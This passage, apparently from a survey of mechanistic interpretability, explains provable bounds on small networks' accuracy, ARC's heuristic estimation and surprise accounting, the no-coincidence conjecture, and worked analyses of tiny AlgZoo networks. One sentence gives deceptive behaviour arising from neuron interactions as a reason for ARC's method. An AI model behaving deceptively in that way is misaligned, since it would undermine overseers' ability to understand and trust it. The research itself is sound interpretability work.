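In one of their examples, a neuron tests whether the combined reordering belongs to this block. The first reordering contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether it moves item 5 to slot 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether it fills slot 1 from slot 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The contributions cancel exactly when the slots match, which means item 5 ends up in slot 1. Otherwise, the combined reordering can't be in the block. There are 25 such combinations of item and slot, and together they identify the answer.

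Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were correct about individual neurons but missed how the neurons work together. In a typical case, the weights contain five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each reordering's matrix simply permutes them. There is a neuron for every pair of these vectors, b and b′, which makes 25. For inputs x and y, the score for the answer z is

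score(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′)

where ρ gives the matrix for a reordering, a is a fixed vector, and the sum runs over all pairs. Changing x or y only shuffles the vectors. Since the sum includes every pair anyway, the right answer gets the same score on every input, and the wrong answers always share out the same set of scores. If an idealised network of this form is right on one input, it is right on all 14,400.

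Wu and colleagues turned this into a proof for real networks:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Run it once to find how far the right answer leads.
3. Bound how much the real network's scores can reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network, and the real network can reduce the lead by at most 6, the real network must also be right.

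They applied this to 100 trained networks. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every input, and gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. For about half of the networks the bound was 0%, and these failures led the researchers to discover that their explanation was incomplete. Many of these networks differed from the explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron.

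Wu and colleagues' proof from the coset account gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. This is weaker evidence against the account than it looks, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and they concede that they may have assumed the worst more often than necessary. But the usual tests were no better at judging the account. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, the results still supported it.

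The new account also explained why networks learn one representation much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. Wu and colleagues found that the common one needs a set of only five vectors, and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

### Neurons that compute an integral

A similar gap remained in modular addition, where researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its ReLU neurons turn one into the other. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for transformers with fixed attention, the kind that Zhong and colleagues had called Pizza networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 of these networks to add modulo 59.

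As in the network that He and colleagues studied, each neuron's main wave has some phase φ in its input and 2φ in its output weights. If there were infinitely many neurons, with every phase equally represented, adding up their outputs would amount to computing an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs from −π to π, and k is the frequency, converted to an angle. The right-hand side is the cosine score that picks out the correct answer. A real network has only 512 neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve with rectangles, one per neuron.

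This makes the error easy to bound. The part of the curve that matters never has a slope steeper than 2, so a rectangle of width w, centred on its neuron's phase, is off by at most w²/2. This bound holds for every a, b and c, so one pass over the neurons covers all inputs. In the main network, the proven bounds on the relative error were between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. A bound of 100% would have been worthless, so the explanation proves some of the network's precision, but most of it remains unproven. The bounds also apply only to the MLP's output and do not give an accuracy for the whole network.

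Another result from Yip and colleagues complicates the division into Clocks and Pizzas. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their main network's scores, while the Pizza formula explained 86%. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which helps the network produce the right answer when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza algorithm fails.

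### Attempts on larger networks

All these proofs required people to write a new argument for each kind of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared list of features. The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error before layer l) + new error at layer l

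K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, an early error could grow by a factor of 59,049, which is the same obstacle as before. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, a penalised crosscoder retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. Training explanations to be easy to prove may be more promising than looking for better proofs about existing explanations.

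Other groups prove more limited claims with neural network verifiers, programs that bound a network's output over a continuous region of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect an image model and a proposed circuit to the same input and prove that their outputs stay close throughout a small region of inputs. Tiny changes to the input broke this agreement for circuits that ordinary sampling methods had found.

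Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do something similar for sparse autoencoders and transcoders on language models, using regions that cover synonym replacements. For an autoencoder on GPT-2, training with the proof in mind lowered the proven maximum error by about 90%, but they could guarantee survival under such replacements for only two or three of the 20 most active features. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is fragile. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next word 21% of the time. The verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff treat each layer separately. Both studies show that a simpler description matches the network near particular inputs, but they don't prove how often the network is right.

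AI systems that write proofs could also remove the need for manual work, but recent work addresses related problems instead. *Spec2Weights* (2026) covers small networks that a language model writes from a specification, and certifies the inputs on which they are exact. *TorchLean* (2026) lets researchers define, run and verify a network within the proof-checking language Lean. This guards against certifying a slightly different network from the one people use, for instance because of an export error.

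### Do proofs demand too much?

With a proof, a mistaken explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false. Wu and colleagues require their verification program to give a valid lower bound whatever explanation it receives, so a person or an AI system could supply the explanation without anyone having to trust it. None of the tests in the previous section offers this protection. A proof also accounts for failures too rare for sampling to find.

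For rare failures, though, a bound has to be extremely tight to be useful. The networks that find the largest of four numbers are wrong on about 0.08% of inputs, but the cubic proof guarantees only that the error rate is at most 4.7%, nearly 60 times as high. Such a proof could not rule out a catastrophe on one input in a million. Proofs also require a formal definition of a right answer, which is easy to give for the largest of four numbers but much harder for most of what people want from a language model.

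ARC funded the work by Gross and colleagues, but considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to account for every way parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with why the network works. Any proof about the curve detector that Olah and colleagues studied would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the evidence from the earlier layer. Researchers normally assume that no such detector exists unless they find one.

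It is very hard to prove that something has no hidden structure. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although that is clearly the best guess. ARC proposes to reason about networks in the same way, by assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out and revising the estimate if more is found. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones to avoid accumulating errors. But Gross said in the 2025 interview that no obstacle to scaling proofs had seemed fundamental so far, and that it might be possible to rearrange networks so that what usually works does so systematically.

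ARC tried its approach on the same networks that find the largest number. Its calculation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, such an estimate can be too high. If a network contains an anti-curve detector that nobody has noticed, a proven bound will still hold, but an estimate made by assuming there was none may be badly wrong.

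## Can an explanation be a numerical estimate instead of a proof?

Mathematicians often have a good idea of an answer long before they can prove it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe a method behind many of these guesses: treat two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection, then revise the estimate. In symbols, the default is

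E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

where E stands for an average. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. The method was already common, and the mathematician Terence Tao had described it in almost the same terms. Christiano and colleagues asked whether anyone could turn it into an exact procedure, as logicians had done for proofs.

### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Among the whole numbers up to N, roughly one in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x being prime were independent of x + 2 being prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)².

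But they are related. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, neither would be divisible by 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In fact this happens only when x leaves a remainder of 2, which is one time in three, so the estimate needs a factor of 3/4. The same reasoning gives 15/16 for divisibility by 5 and 35/36 for 7. Together, the corrections come to

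2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … ≈ 1.32

Below one million, the uncorrected method predicts about 6,250 pairs (allowing for primes becoming rarer as x grows), and the corrected one predicts about 8,250. The actual number is 8,169.

The same default can also fail completely. Applied to x and x + 1, it predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many such pairs are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The method's probabilities account for ordinary luck, such as finding no twin primes in a short interval, but not for the possibility that someone will notice a new connection.

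To see how widely the method applies, Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures, but they warn against taking this figure too seriously because they themselves judged which arguments were convincing.

### A circuit with three inputs

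Christiano and colleagues propose Boolean circuits as a simpler place to study such estimates. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when its input bits are random. In their example, the simplest method gives nearly twice the right answer. A circuit that reproduces their figures takes three bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and works like this:

1. D is 1 if z₁ and z₃ differ. The probability is 1/2.
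2. F is 1 if z₁ or z₂ is 1, and G is 1 if z₂ or z₃ is 1. Each has a probability of 3/4.
3. A is 1 if F and D are both 1, and B is 1 if G and D are both 1. If the gates are unrelated, each has a probability of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.
4. The output is 1 if A and B differ. If they are unrelated, the probability is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%.

The true figure is 2/8, since only the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produce a 1. The estimate is too high because A and B both depend on D, which makes them equal more often than if they were independent.

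Once someone points this out, the estimate can take D into account first and then treat F and G as unrelated. If D is 0, the output is 0. If D is 1, treating F and G as unrelated gives a probability of 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 that they differ. Since D is 1 half the time, the new estimate is 3/16, or about 19%. The exact answer is 1/4. When D is 1, exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1, so one of F and G must be 1 and the other equals z₂. They therefore differ when z₂ is 0, which happens half the time, and multiplying by the probability that D is 1 gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

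A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the error has doubled from 1 to 2. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who selects arguments in order to mislead will usually succeed.

### What a general method would have to satisfy

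They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that receives a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, even with no arguments. They want it to meet six requirements:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- A proof that a quantity is not negative can be turned into an argument that keeps its estimate from being negative.
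- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

An estimator can easily fail these requirements. For example, one estimator always picks the midpoint between the highest and lowest values not yet ruled out. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nothing else is known, it returns 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products must equal 1 and the others 0, so the products add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six requirements.

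ARC later tried to add another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, the best guess for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120 is 20 × 4.5 = 90 before any of the digits are calculated. The digit for √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. If these changes had been predictable, the original estimate should already have included them.

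ARC tried two ways of making this precise. One required an estimator's prediction of its own later estimate to equal its current estimate. But an estimator could meet this requirement by detecting such questions and returning its current estimate. Even the simplest case involves the estimator's own code, so the requirement does little to narrow the search for a good estimator.

The other was to require that errors average zero over a collection of problems and be uncorrelated with the simpler estimates the estimator combines. Linear regression can achieve this in principle, but ARC proved that finding the right regression weights can be NP-hard, which means that no fast method is known or likely to exist. This holds even for a natural problem, estimating the average product of correlated Gaussian variables. In another problem, regression could give a negative estimate for a sum of products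 of non-negative numbers. ARC was satisfied with neither version and left the question open.

### Deducing an average instead of sampling it

ARC has since concentrated on the more concrete goal of producing mechanistic estimates that are accurate relative to the compute they use. Mechanistic estimates don't depend on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

In ARC's example, a circuit takes n bits, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. The sampling estimate of the average is 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because only the 100 known outputs change to 1 and the default of 0 still applies to the other inputs. With n = 20, that is about 0.0001.

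Sampling is the better guide here, since 100 ones in a row are very unlikely to be luck. ARC answers that if the circuit always outputs 1, there should be a short explanation of why, and the mechanistic estimate should change only when it incorporates that explanation. The samples are strong evidence that a reason exists, but they don't show what it is.

In another of ARC's examples, the cautious approach does better. Each whole number is given the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Sampling adds up the values of m numbers and divides by m. With 100 samples, the error is typically about 0.1. The mechanistic estimate assumes that the values are unrelated and average zero, so it divides the same total by 2³⁰ instead. The result is very close to zero, which is accurate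 because the +1s and −1s almost cancel. The Riemann hypothesis implies that over long ranges they cancel about as well as coin flips would.

ARC says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". As a rough test, it suggests checking whether a method avoids random sampling. The prime factor example is an exception, because a mechanistic method may examine randomly chosen numbers as long as it assumes nothing about the rest. ARC's 2026 overview also applies this rule inside the network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic method can't assume that they are correlated in general, even if the samples came from a model of the activations deduced from the weights. Without this rule, someone could build a complicated object from the weights, sample from it, and call the result a deduction.

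The overview also describes mechanistic methods as breaking a network into simple pieces that can't "conspire". Studying neurons one at a time would not be enough, because deceptive behaviour could come from how they interact. These descriptions are enough to classify the easy cases, but whether a hybrid method counts as mechanistic is a matter of judgement. Without a more precise definition, nobody can strictly prove or refute a claim about what all mechanistic methods can do.

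### Error for a given amount of compute

A crude estimate can still be mechanistic. If a network has to choose between ten answers, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that requires no analysis. ARC therefore needs a way to measure the quality of estimates, and usually uses the mean squared error that a method reaches for a given amount of compute. For sampling, this error is the variance divided by N after N runs.

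For the three-input circuit, the variance is 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.1875, so each estimate is worth a certain number of samples:

| Estimate | Value | Squared error | Samples for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all gates as unrelated | 30/64 | 0.048 | 4 |
| Take D into account | 3/16 | 0.0039 | 48 |
| Use the full explanation | 1/4 | 0 | Unlimited |

An estimate beats sampling if it takes less compute than the runs counted in the last column. For this circuit, checking all eight possible inputs would be easier than estimating or sampling, but checking every input is impossible when a circuit has hundreds of input variables.

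A single estimate can be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over many networks, either trained from different random starting weights or made by adding noise to the weights of one network. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about a network's structure, always does at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

Deduction could improve most on sampling when events are rare. Christiano and colleagues note that distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, whereas for many circuits a short argument can distinguish them. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, covers experiments on transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the network's internals outperformed ordinary sampling but did worse than more sophisticated sampling methods designed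 to find the rare event.

### Counting the coincidences

Surprise accounting measures how much of a network's behaviour an explanation leaves to coincidence. It counts in bits: an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a fair coin landing heads is worth one bit. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The explanation's own surprise comes from every check that could have failed but didn't.

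ARC illustrates this with a circuit that has eight input bits. The inputs go into two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. How surprising that is depends on what someone has noticed:

1. **Nothing.** Each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits.
2. **The last gate is an OR.** This costs 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, so the outputs cost 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits. The total is 107.25.
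3. **The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern.** In the first layer, a NOT gate appears in one half exactly where it is missing from the other. In later layers, the two halves match. Checking this for 15 pairs of connections costs 15 more bits, and it makes the two results slightly likely to disagree. The chance of TRUE rises to 78.125%, and the total falls only to 107.17.
4. **Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR.** This costs 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half now always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE. Nothing is left to explain, and the total is 16 + 7 = 23 bits.

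The last explanation happens to be a proof, but surprise accounting also scores partial explanations. It prevents a short summary from passing as a full explanation, too. Someone could summarize the whole pattern as "the bottom half is the opposite of the top half", but this still has 23 bits of surprise, because 23 separate details had to fit.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. The designer of this circuit chose the top half at random and made the bottom half its opposite, which fixed 23 two-way choices, or 23 bits. This equals the total surprise, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By the same standard, a lookup table could fully explain a network that has memorised a list of facts.

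The amount of optimisation is much harder to determine for a trained network. The number of bits in its weights gives an upper limit, but the true amount could be far lower. ARC now works mainly with squared error, which is easier to measure and more relevant to estimating rare failures. ARC generally considers full understanding harder than matching the performance of sampling.

Singular learning theory, a geometric theory of statistical learning, offers a different number, the local learning coefficient λ, which measures a network's complexity but doesn't explain its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes λ using the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the trained network's. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, they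 form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that, in general, λ is half the number of parameters in a regular model and lower in a singular one such as a neural network. *Patterning* (2026) uses λ to rank solutions with the same loss, since Bayesian learning favours the simpler one. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, treats it as an open question whether the theory predicts which solutions ordinary training selects. Two networks with the same λ could compute different things, and λ gives no way to work out where either of them fails.

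### Does every surprising behaviour have a reason?

ARC's programme depends on explanations existing. ARC is optimistic that they do because the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were threes instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. A trained network's low loss would be an enormous coincidence if its weights were random, so on this view the low loss should have an explanation too.

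Small coincidences don't need a reason. Hilton considers the roughly 1,000 possibilities that 10 bits can specify. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. The principle applies only when far more coincidences occur than chance would predict.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a formal conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. The circuits take in and put out 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind, and if the outputs behave randomly, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is

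(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, an average circuit has about 1,000 such inputs, and the chance of having none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have none, such as one that flips every bit, where the reason is clear.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program such that, for every circuit with this coincidence, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the program accept the circuit, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does. The program may wrongly accept some circuits, so the advice doesn't have to be a proof. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of showing the coincidence. Pointing out that structure should be enough for the program to accept the circuit, although it doesn't prove that the circuit shows the coincidence.

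The conjecture needs this tolerance for error because, if the 99% were 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. ARC also had to abandon earlier versions, including one about circuits that always output 1, because many kinds of random circuit do this anyway and a program could check for it by trying a few inputs. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the current version implies much stronger ones.

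ARC says that if the conjecture were refuted, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction. But even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that suitable advice exists, not that anyone can find it.

### Random networks as a test case

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) asked when random neural networks behave enough like random functions to replace them. If random networks tend to give similar outputs for different inputs, a striking pattern in those outputs may not be a coincidence.

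Take two inputs, and let k be the correlation, over random choices of weights, between the sums that a neuron computes for them. Dunbar and Aaronson scale the weights so that these sums keep a variance of 1 from layer to layer. In a very wide network, the correlation in the next layer is then approximately

k′ = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²]

where σ is the activation function, z is a standard Gaussian variable, and z₁ and z₂ are two such variables with correlation k.

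With ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.61 after one layer, then 0.68 and 0.74, and keeps rising towards 1, so the distinction between the inputs is gradually lost. Subtracting ReLU's average output on a standard Gaussian, about 0.40, makes the correlation fall instead, from 0.5 to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and on towards zero. Dunbar and Aaronson show that the correlation tends to zero exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on a standard Gaussian. The function tanh also meets these conditions.

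They therefore propose a version of ARC's conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that no input of +1s and −1s produces an output whose entries are all negative. But as worded, this coincidence doesn't look rare enough. Each output is all negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and there are 2ⁿ inputs, so if the outputs are independent, about 37% of random networks will show the coincidence. Each of these networks would need advice that the program accepts, but the conjecture allows such advice for only 1% of random networks. Requiring only a fixed half of the entries to be negative would fix this, since the chance that no input meets the condition would then be about e^(−2^(n/2)).

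The independence is also weaker than for reversible circuits, where the dependence between outputs shrinks exponentially with size. For networks of practical size, Dunbar and Aaronson can show only that it shrinks as a power of the size. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true. If ARC's original conjecture is false, they would take this as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and would expect to find them inside AI models.

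## How much of a network with a few hundred parameters can be explained?

Random networks are useful for testing whether explanations exist. Training adds structure that nobody designed, and explaining a trained network means finding it. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo* so that researchers could try this on very small trained networks. It contains recurrent networks and transformers in four families, each trained on a different task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. This family includes the ten-weight network from the first section.

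Two numbers fix the size of a network in this family: d, the number of neurons, and n, the length of the list. The network has three weight matrices and nothing else to adjust:

- W_in has d weights, one from the incoming number to each neuron.
- W_rec has d² weights, one from each neuron to each neuron.
- W_out has nd weights, from the neurons to the n scores.

That makes d + d² + nd parameters. All activations h start at zero. For each number x in the list, the network computes

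new h = ReLU(W_rec h + W_in x)

and after the last number the scores are W_out h. The position with the highest score is the answer.

ARC has analysed three of these networks in detail, and in each case used what it learned to set the weights of a better network by hand.

| Neurons | List length | Parameters | Trained accuracy | Hand-built accuracy | ARC's estimate against sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
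| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.992% | 100% | Far cheaper |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | About equal |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | None yet |

The perfect network in the first row is the one from the first section with weights of +1 and −1. On the list (1, 2), it ends with A = 1 and B = 0. This gives scores of 1 and −1, so the network correctly answers "first".

### Ten parameters

The trained version has less tidy weights, but some of the untidiness doesn't affect the scores. For example, we can double every weight going into a ReLU neuron and halve every weight coming out without changing any score. ARC uses this kind of rescaling to make the two incoming weights exactly +1 and −1.

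Now suppose the first number, x₀, is positive. After the first step A holds x₀ and B holds zero. Call A's weight on itself −s and its weight on B c. After the second step,

A = ReLU(x₁ − s·x₀)
B = ReLU(c·x₀ − x₁)

In the trained network, s is between 0 and 1, and c is at least 1. The score for "first" minus the score for "second" is pA − qB, where p and q are positive numbers that come from the output weights. This difference takes one of three forms, depending on which neurons are active:

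| Size of x₁ | Active neurons | Score for "first" minus score for "second" |
|---|---|---|
| Above c·x₀ | A | p(x₁ − s·x₀) |
| Between s·x₀ and c·x₀ | A and B | (p + q)x₁ − (ps + qc)x₀ |
| Below s·x₀ | B | q(x₁ − c·x₀) |

In the top row x₁ is the larger number and the difference is positive, so the network is right. In the bottom row x₁ is the smaller number and the difference is negative, so the network is right again. It can go wrong only in the middle row, where it switches from one answer to the other at

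x₁ = x₀ × (ps + qc)/(p + q)

The switch should occur at x₁ = x₀, so the fraction should equal 1. When x₀ is negative, the other two weights in W_rec produce three more regions and a second fraction that should also equal 1.

A network can meet these conditions without looking much like the hand-built one. For example, with s = 0.9, c = 1.2, p = 2 and q = 1, the fraction is (1.8 + 1.2)/3 = 1, so the network makes no mistakes for positive x₀. Meeting the conditions depends on the balance between the weights, which can't be judged from any single weight.

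In the trained network, both fractions are within about one part in 2,048 of 1. This gives the error rate. Changing the slope of a 45° line by 1/2,048 turns the line by half as much, or 1/4,096 of a radian. The errors fill two wedges of that width, one for positive x₀ and one for negative, out of a full circle of 2π radians:

error rate ≈ (2/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/12,900

ARC rounds this to 1 in 13,000. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to get this close, while the calculation takes only a handful of operations. Calculating the two fractions exactly would make the estimate more precise.

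ARC also counts the surprise, in bits, of everything it had to check:

- The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in W_rec is larger or smaller than 1 in size: 14 bits.
- Which of the two input numbers has the larger coefficient in each of the four outer regions: 4 bits.
- The near-equality of the two coefficients in each of the two middle regions, to one part in 2¹¹: 22 bits.

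The total is 40 bits. The rescaling adds nothing, because it works for any network of this kind. Almost no surprise remains after the explanation, since the estimate is essentially exact.

The 4 bits in the second item look redundant. In the top row of the table, the coefficients are p and ps, so comparing them only shows whether s is below 1, which the first item has already checked. The same is true of the other three outer regions. Removing these bits would reduce the total from 40 to 36. Either total supports ARC's conclusion, because it has to match the number of bits of optimisation that went into the network, and that number is a rough judgement. Training probably had to make both pairs of coefficients almost equal, which accounts for most of the 40 bits, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this network fully understood.

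### Thirty-two parameters

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking them one at a time soon stops working. Each region adds its own checks, and for a long enough list the surprise of the explanation would exceed the number of bits in the weights. Such an explanation could not count as full understanding by ARC's standard. Checking every region would also take far more compute than sampling.

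The geometry also gets harder as the number of inputs grows. These networks add no constants inside the ReLU, so doubling every input doubles every score. Only the input's direction matters, as in the wedge argument. With two inputs, accuracy is the share of a circle on which the network is correct. With three, it is a share of a sphere's surface, and there is still a formula for the area of a patch with straight sides. With ten, there is no comparably simple formula even for one region.

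For the network with four neurons and lists of three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. The hand-built ten-weight network shows how a symmetry helps. Changing the sign of both inputs makes its two neurons swap roles. For example, (1, 2) gives A = 1 and B = 0, while (−1, −2) gives A = 0 and B = 1. The scores and the correct answer also swap, so checking the three regions with positive x₀ is enough to verify the other three.

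In a trained network, the matching weights might be 0.90 and 0.91 instead of equal. Treating them as equal still halves the work, but it introduces a small error, and checking that the weights nearly match adds surprise. The approximation isn't worthwhile with six regions, but it is when a few matching weights can stand in for many regions.

ARC produced two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and use different amounts of compute. Both roughly match the efficiency of sampling. This result is much weaker than the one for the ten-parameter network, partly because sampling the 32-parameter network takes so little compute. One run takes 56 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take 56,000 and typically give the accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points.

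ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smaller one. The comparison is harder to make here because the errors from the approximate symmetries have to be included in the count, and nobody knows how many bits of optimisation the training supplied.

The hand-built improvement errs on about one list in 10,000, while the trained network errs on about one in 67. Someone who understood only the method, and assumed that the trained network carried it out well, would greatly overestimate the network's accuracy.

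### Neurons that remember the largest number

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers with 16 neurons, far too many steps for a region-by-region check. ARC instead looked for features, as most interpretability researchers would, and found five neurons with simple jobs. It numbers the neurons from 0 to 15, so N2 below is neuron 2. After rescaling, the weights into these five neurons are close to +1, −1 or 0, and rounding them gives

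new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)
new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)
new N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)
new N6 = ReLU(N2 − x)
new N1 = ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x)

where x is the incoming number and the right-hand sides use the activations from the step before.

The first two neurons, N2 and N4, add up to M, the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Both neurons start at zero, so the sum is correct at the start. If the sum is correct when x arrives, N2 becomes M and N4 becomes ReLU(x − M), the amount by which x exceeds M, so their sum is the new maximum. N2 alone holds the maximum from one step earlier.

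N7 becomes ReLU(M − x), which equals the new record minus x. N6 applies the same formula to the older record in N2, which doesn't yet include the number just before x. So N6 equals the largest number other than that one, minus x.

N1 goes back one place further. Let y be the number before x, and let L be the largest number so far when the one before y is left out. At this point N7 holds M − y and N6 holds L − y. Therefore

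N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 = M + (L − y) − (M − y) = L

and N1 becomes ReLU(L − x). This is the largest number with the one two places before x left out, minus x.

Here are the activations as the rounded network reads the numbers 1, 4, 2 and 3:

| Number read | N2 | N4 | N7 | N6 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

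At the end, adding the last number, 3, back to the final three activations gives 4 for N7, which is the largest number in the list. N6 still gives 4 because it leaves out only the 2, but N1 leaves out the 4 and gives 3. Leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and then the maximum falls to the second-largest. So the drop in N1 shows where the largest number was and how large the second-largest is.

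ARC calls these leave-one-out maxima. It extended the pattern to build a 22-neuron network that forms all ten of them and finds the second-largest number 99% of the time.

### Why these descriptions don't give the accuracy

Everything in the previous paragraphs follows from the weights, apart from the rounding. This is more than most circuit analyses offer, because it explains what the neurons do without running the network. Yet ARC cannot derive the 95.3% from this explanation, or even a less accurate estimate that would be competitive with sampling, for three reasons.

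Most of the network is still unexplained. The five neurons were the easy ones because only a few strong weights feed into them. Most of the other eleven have dense connections, so we can't study them a few at a time.

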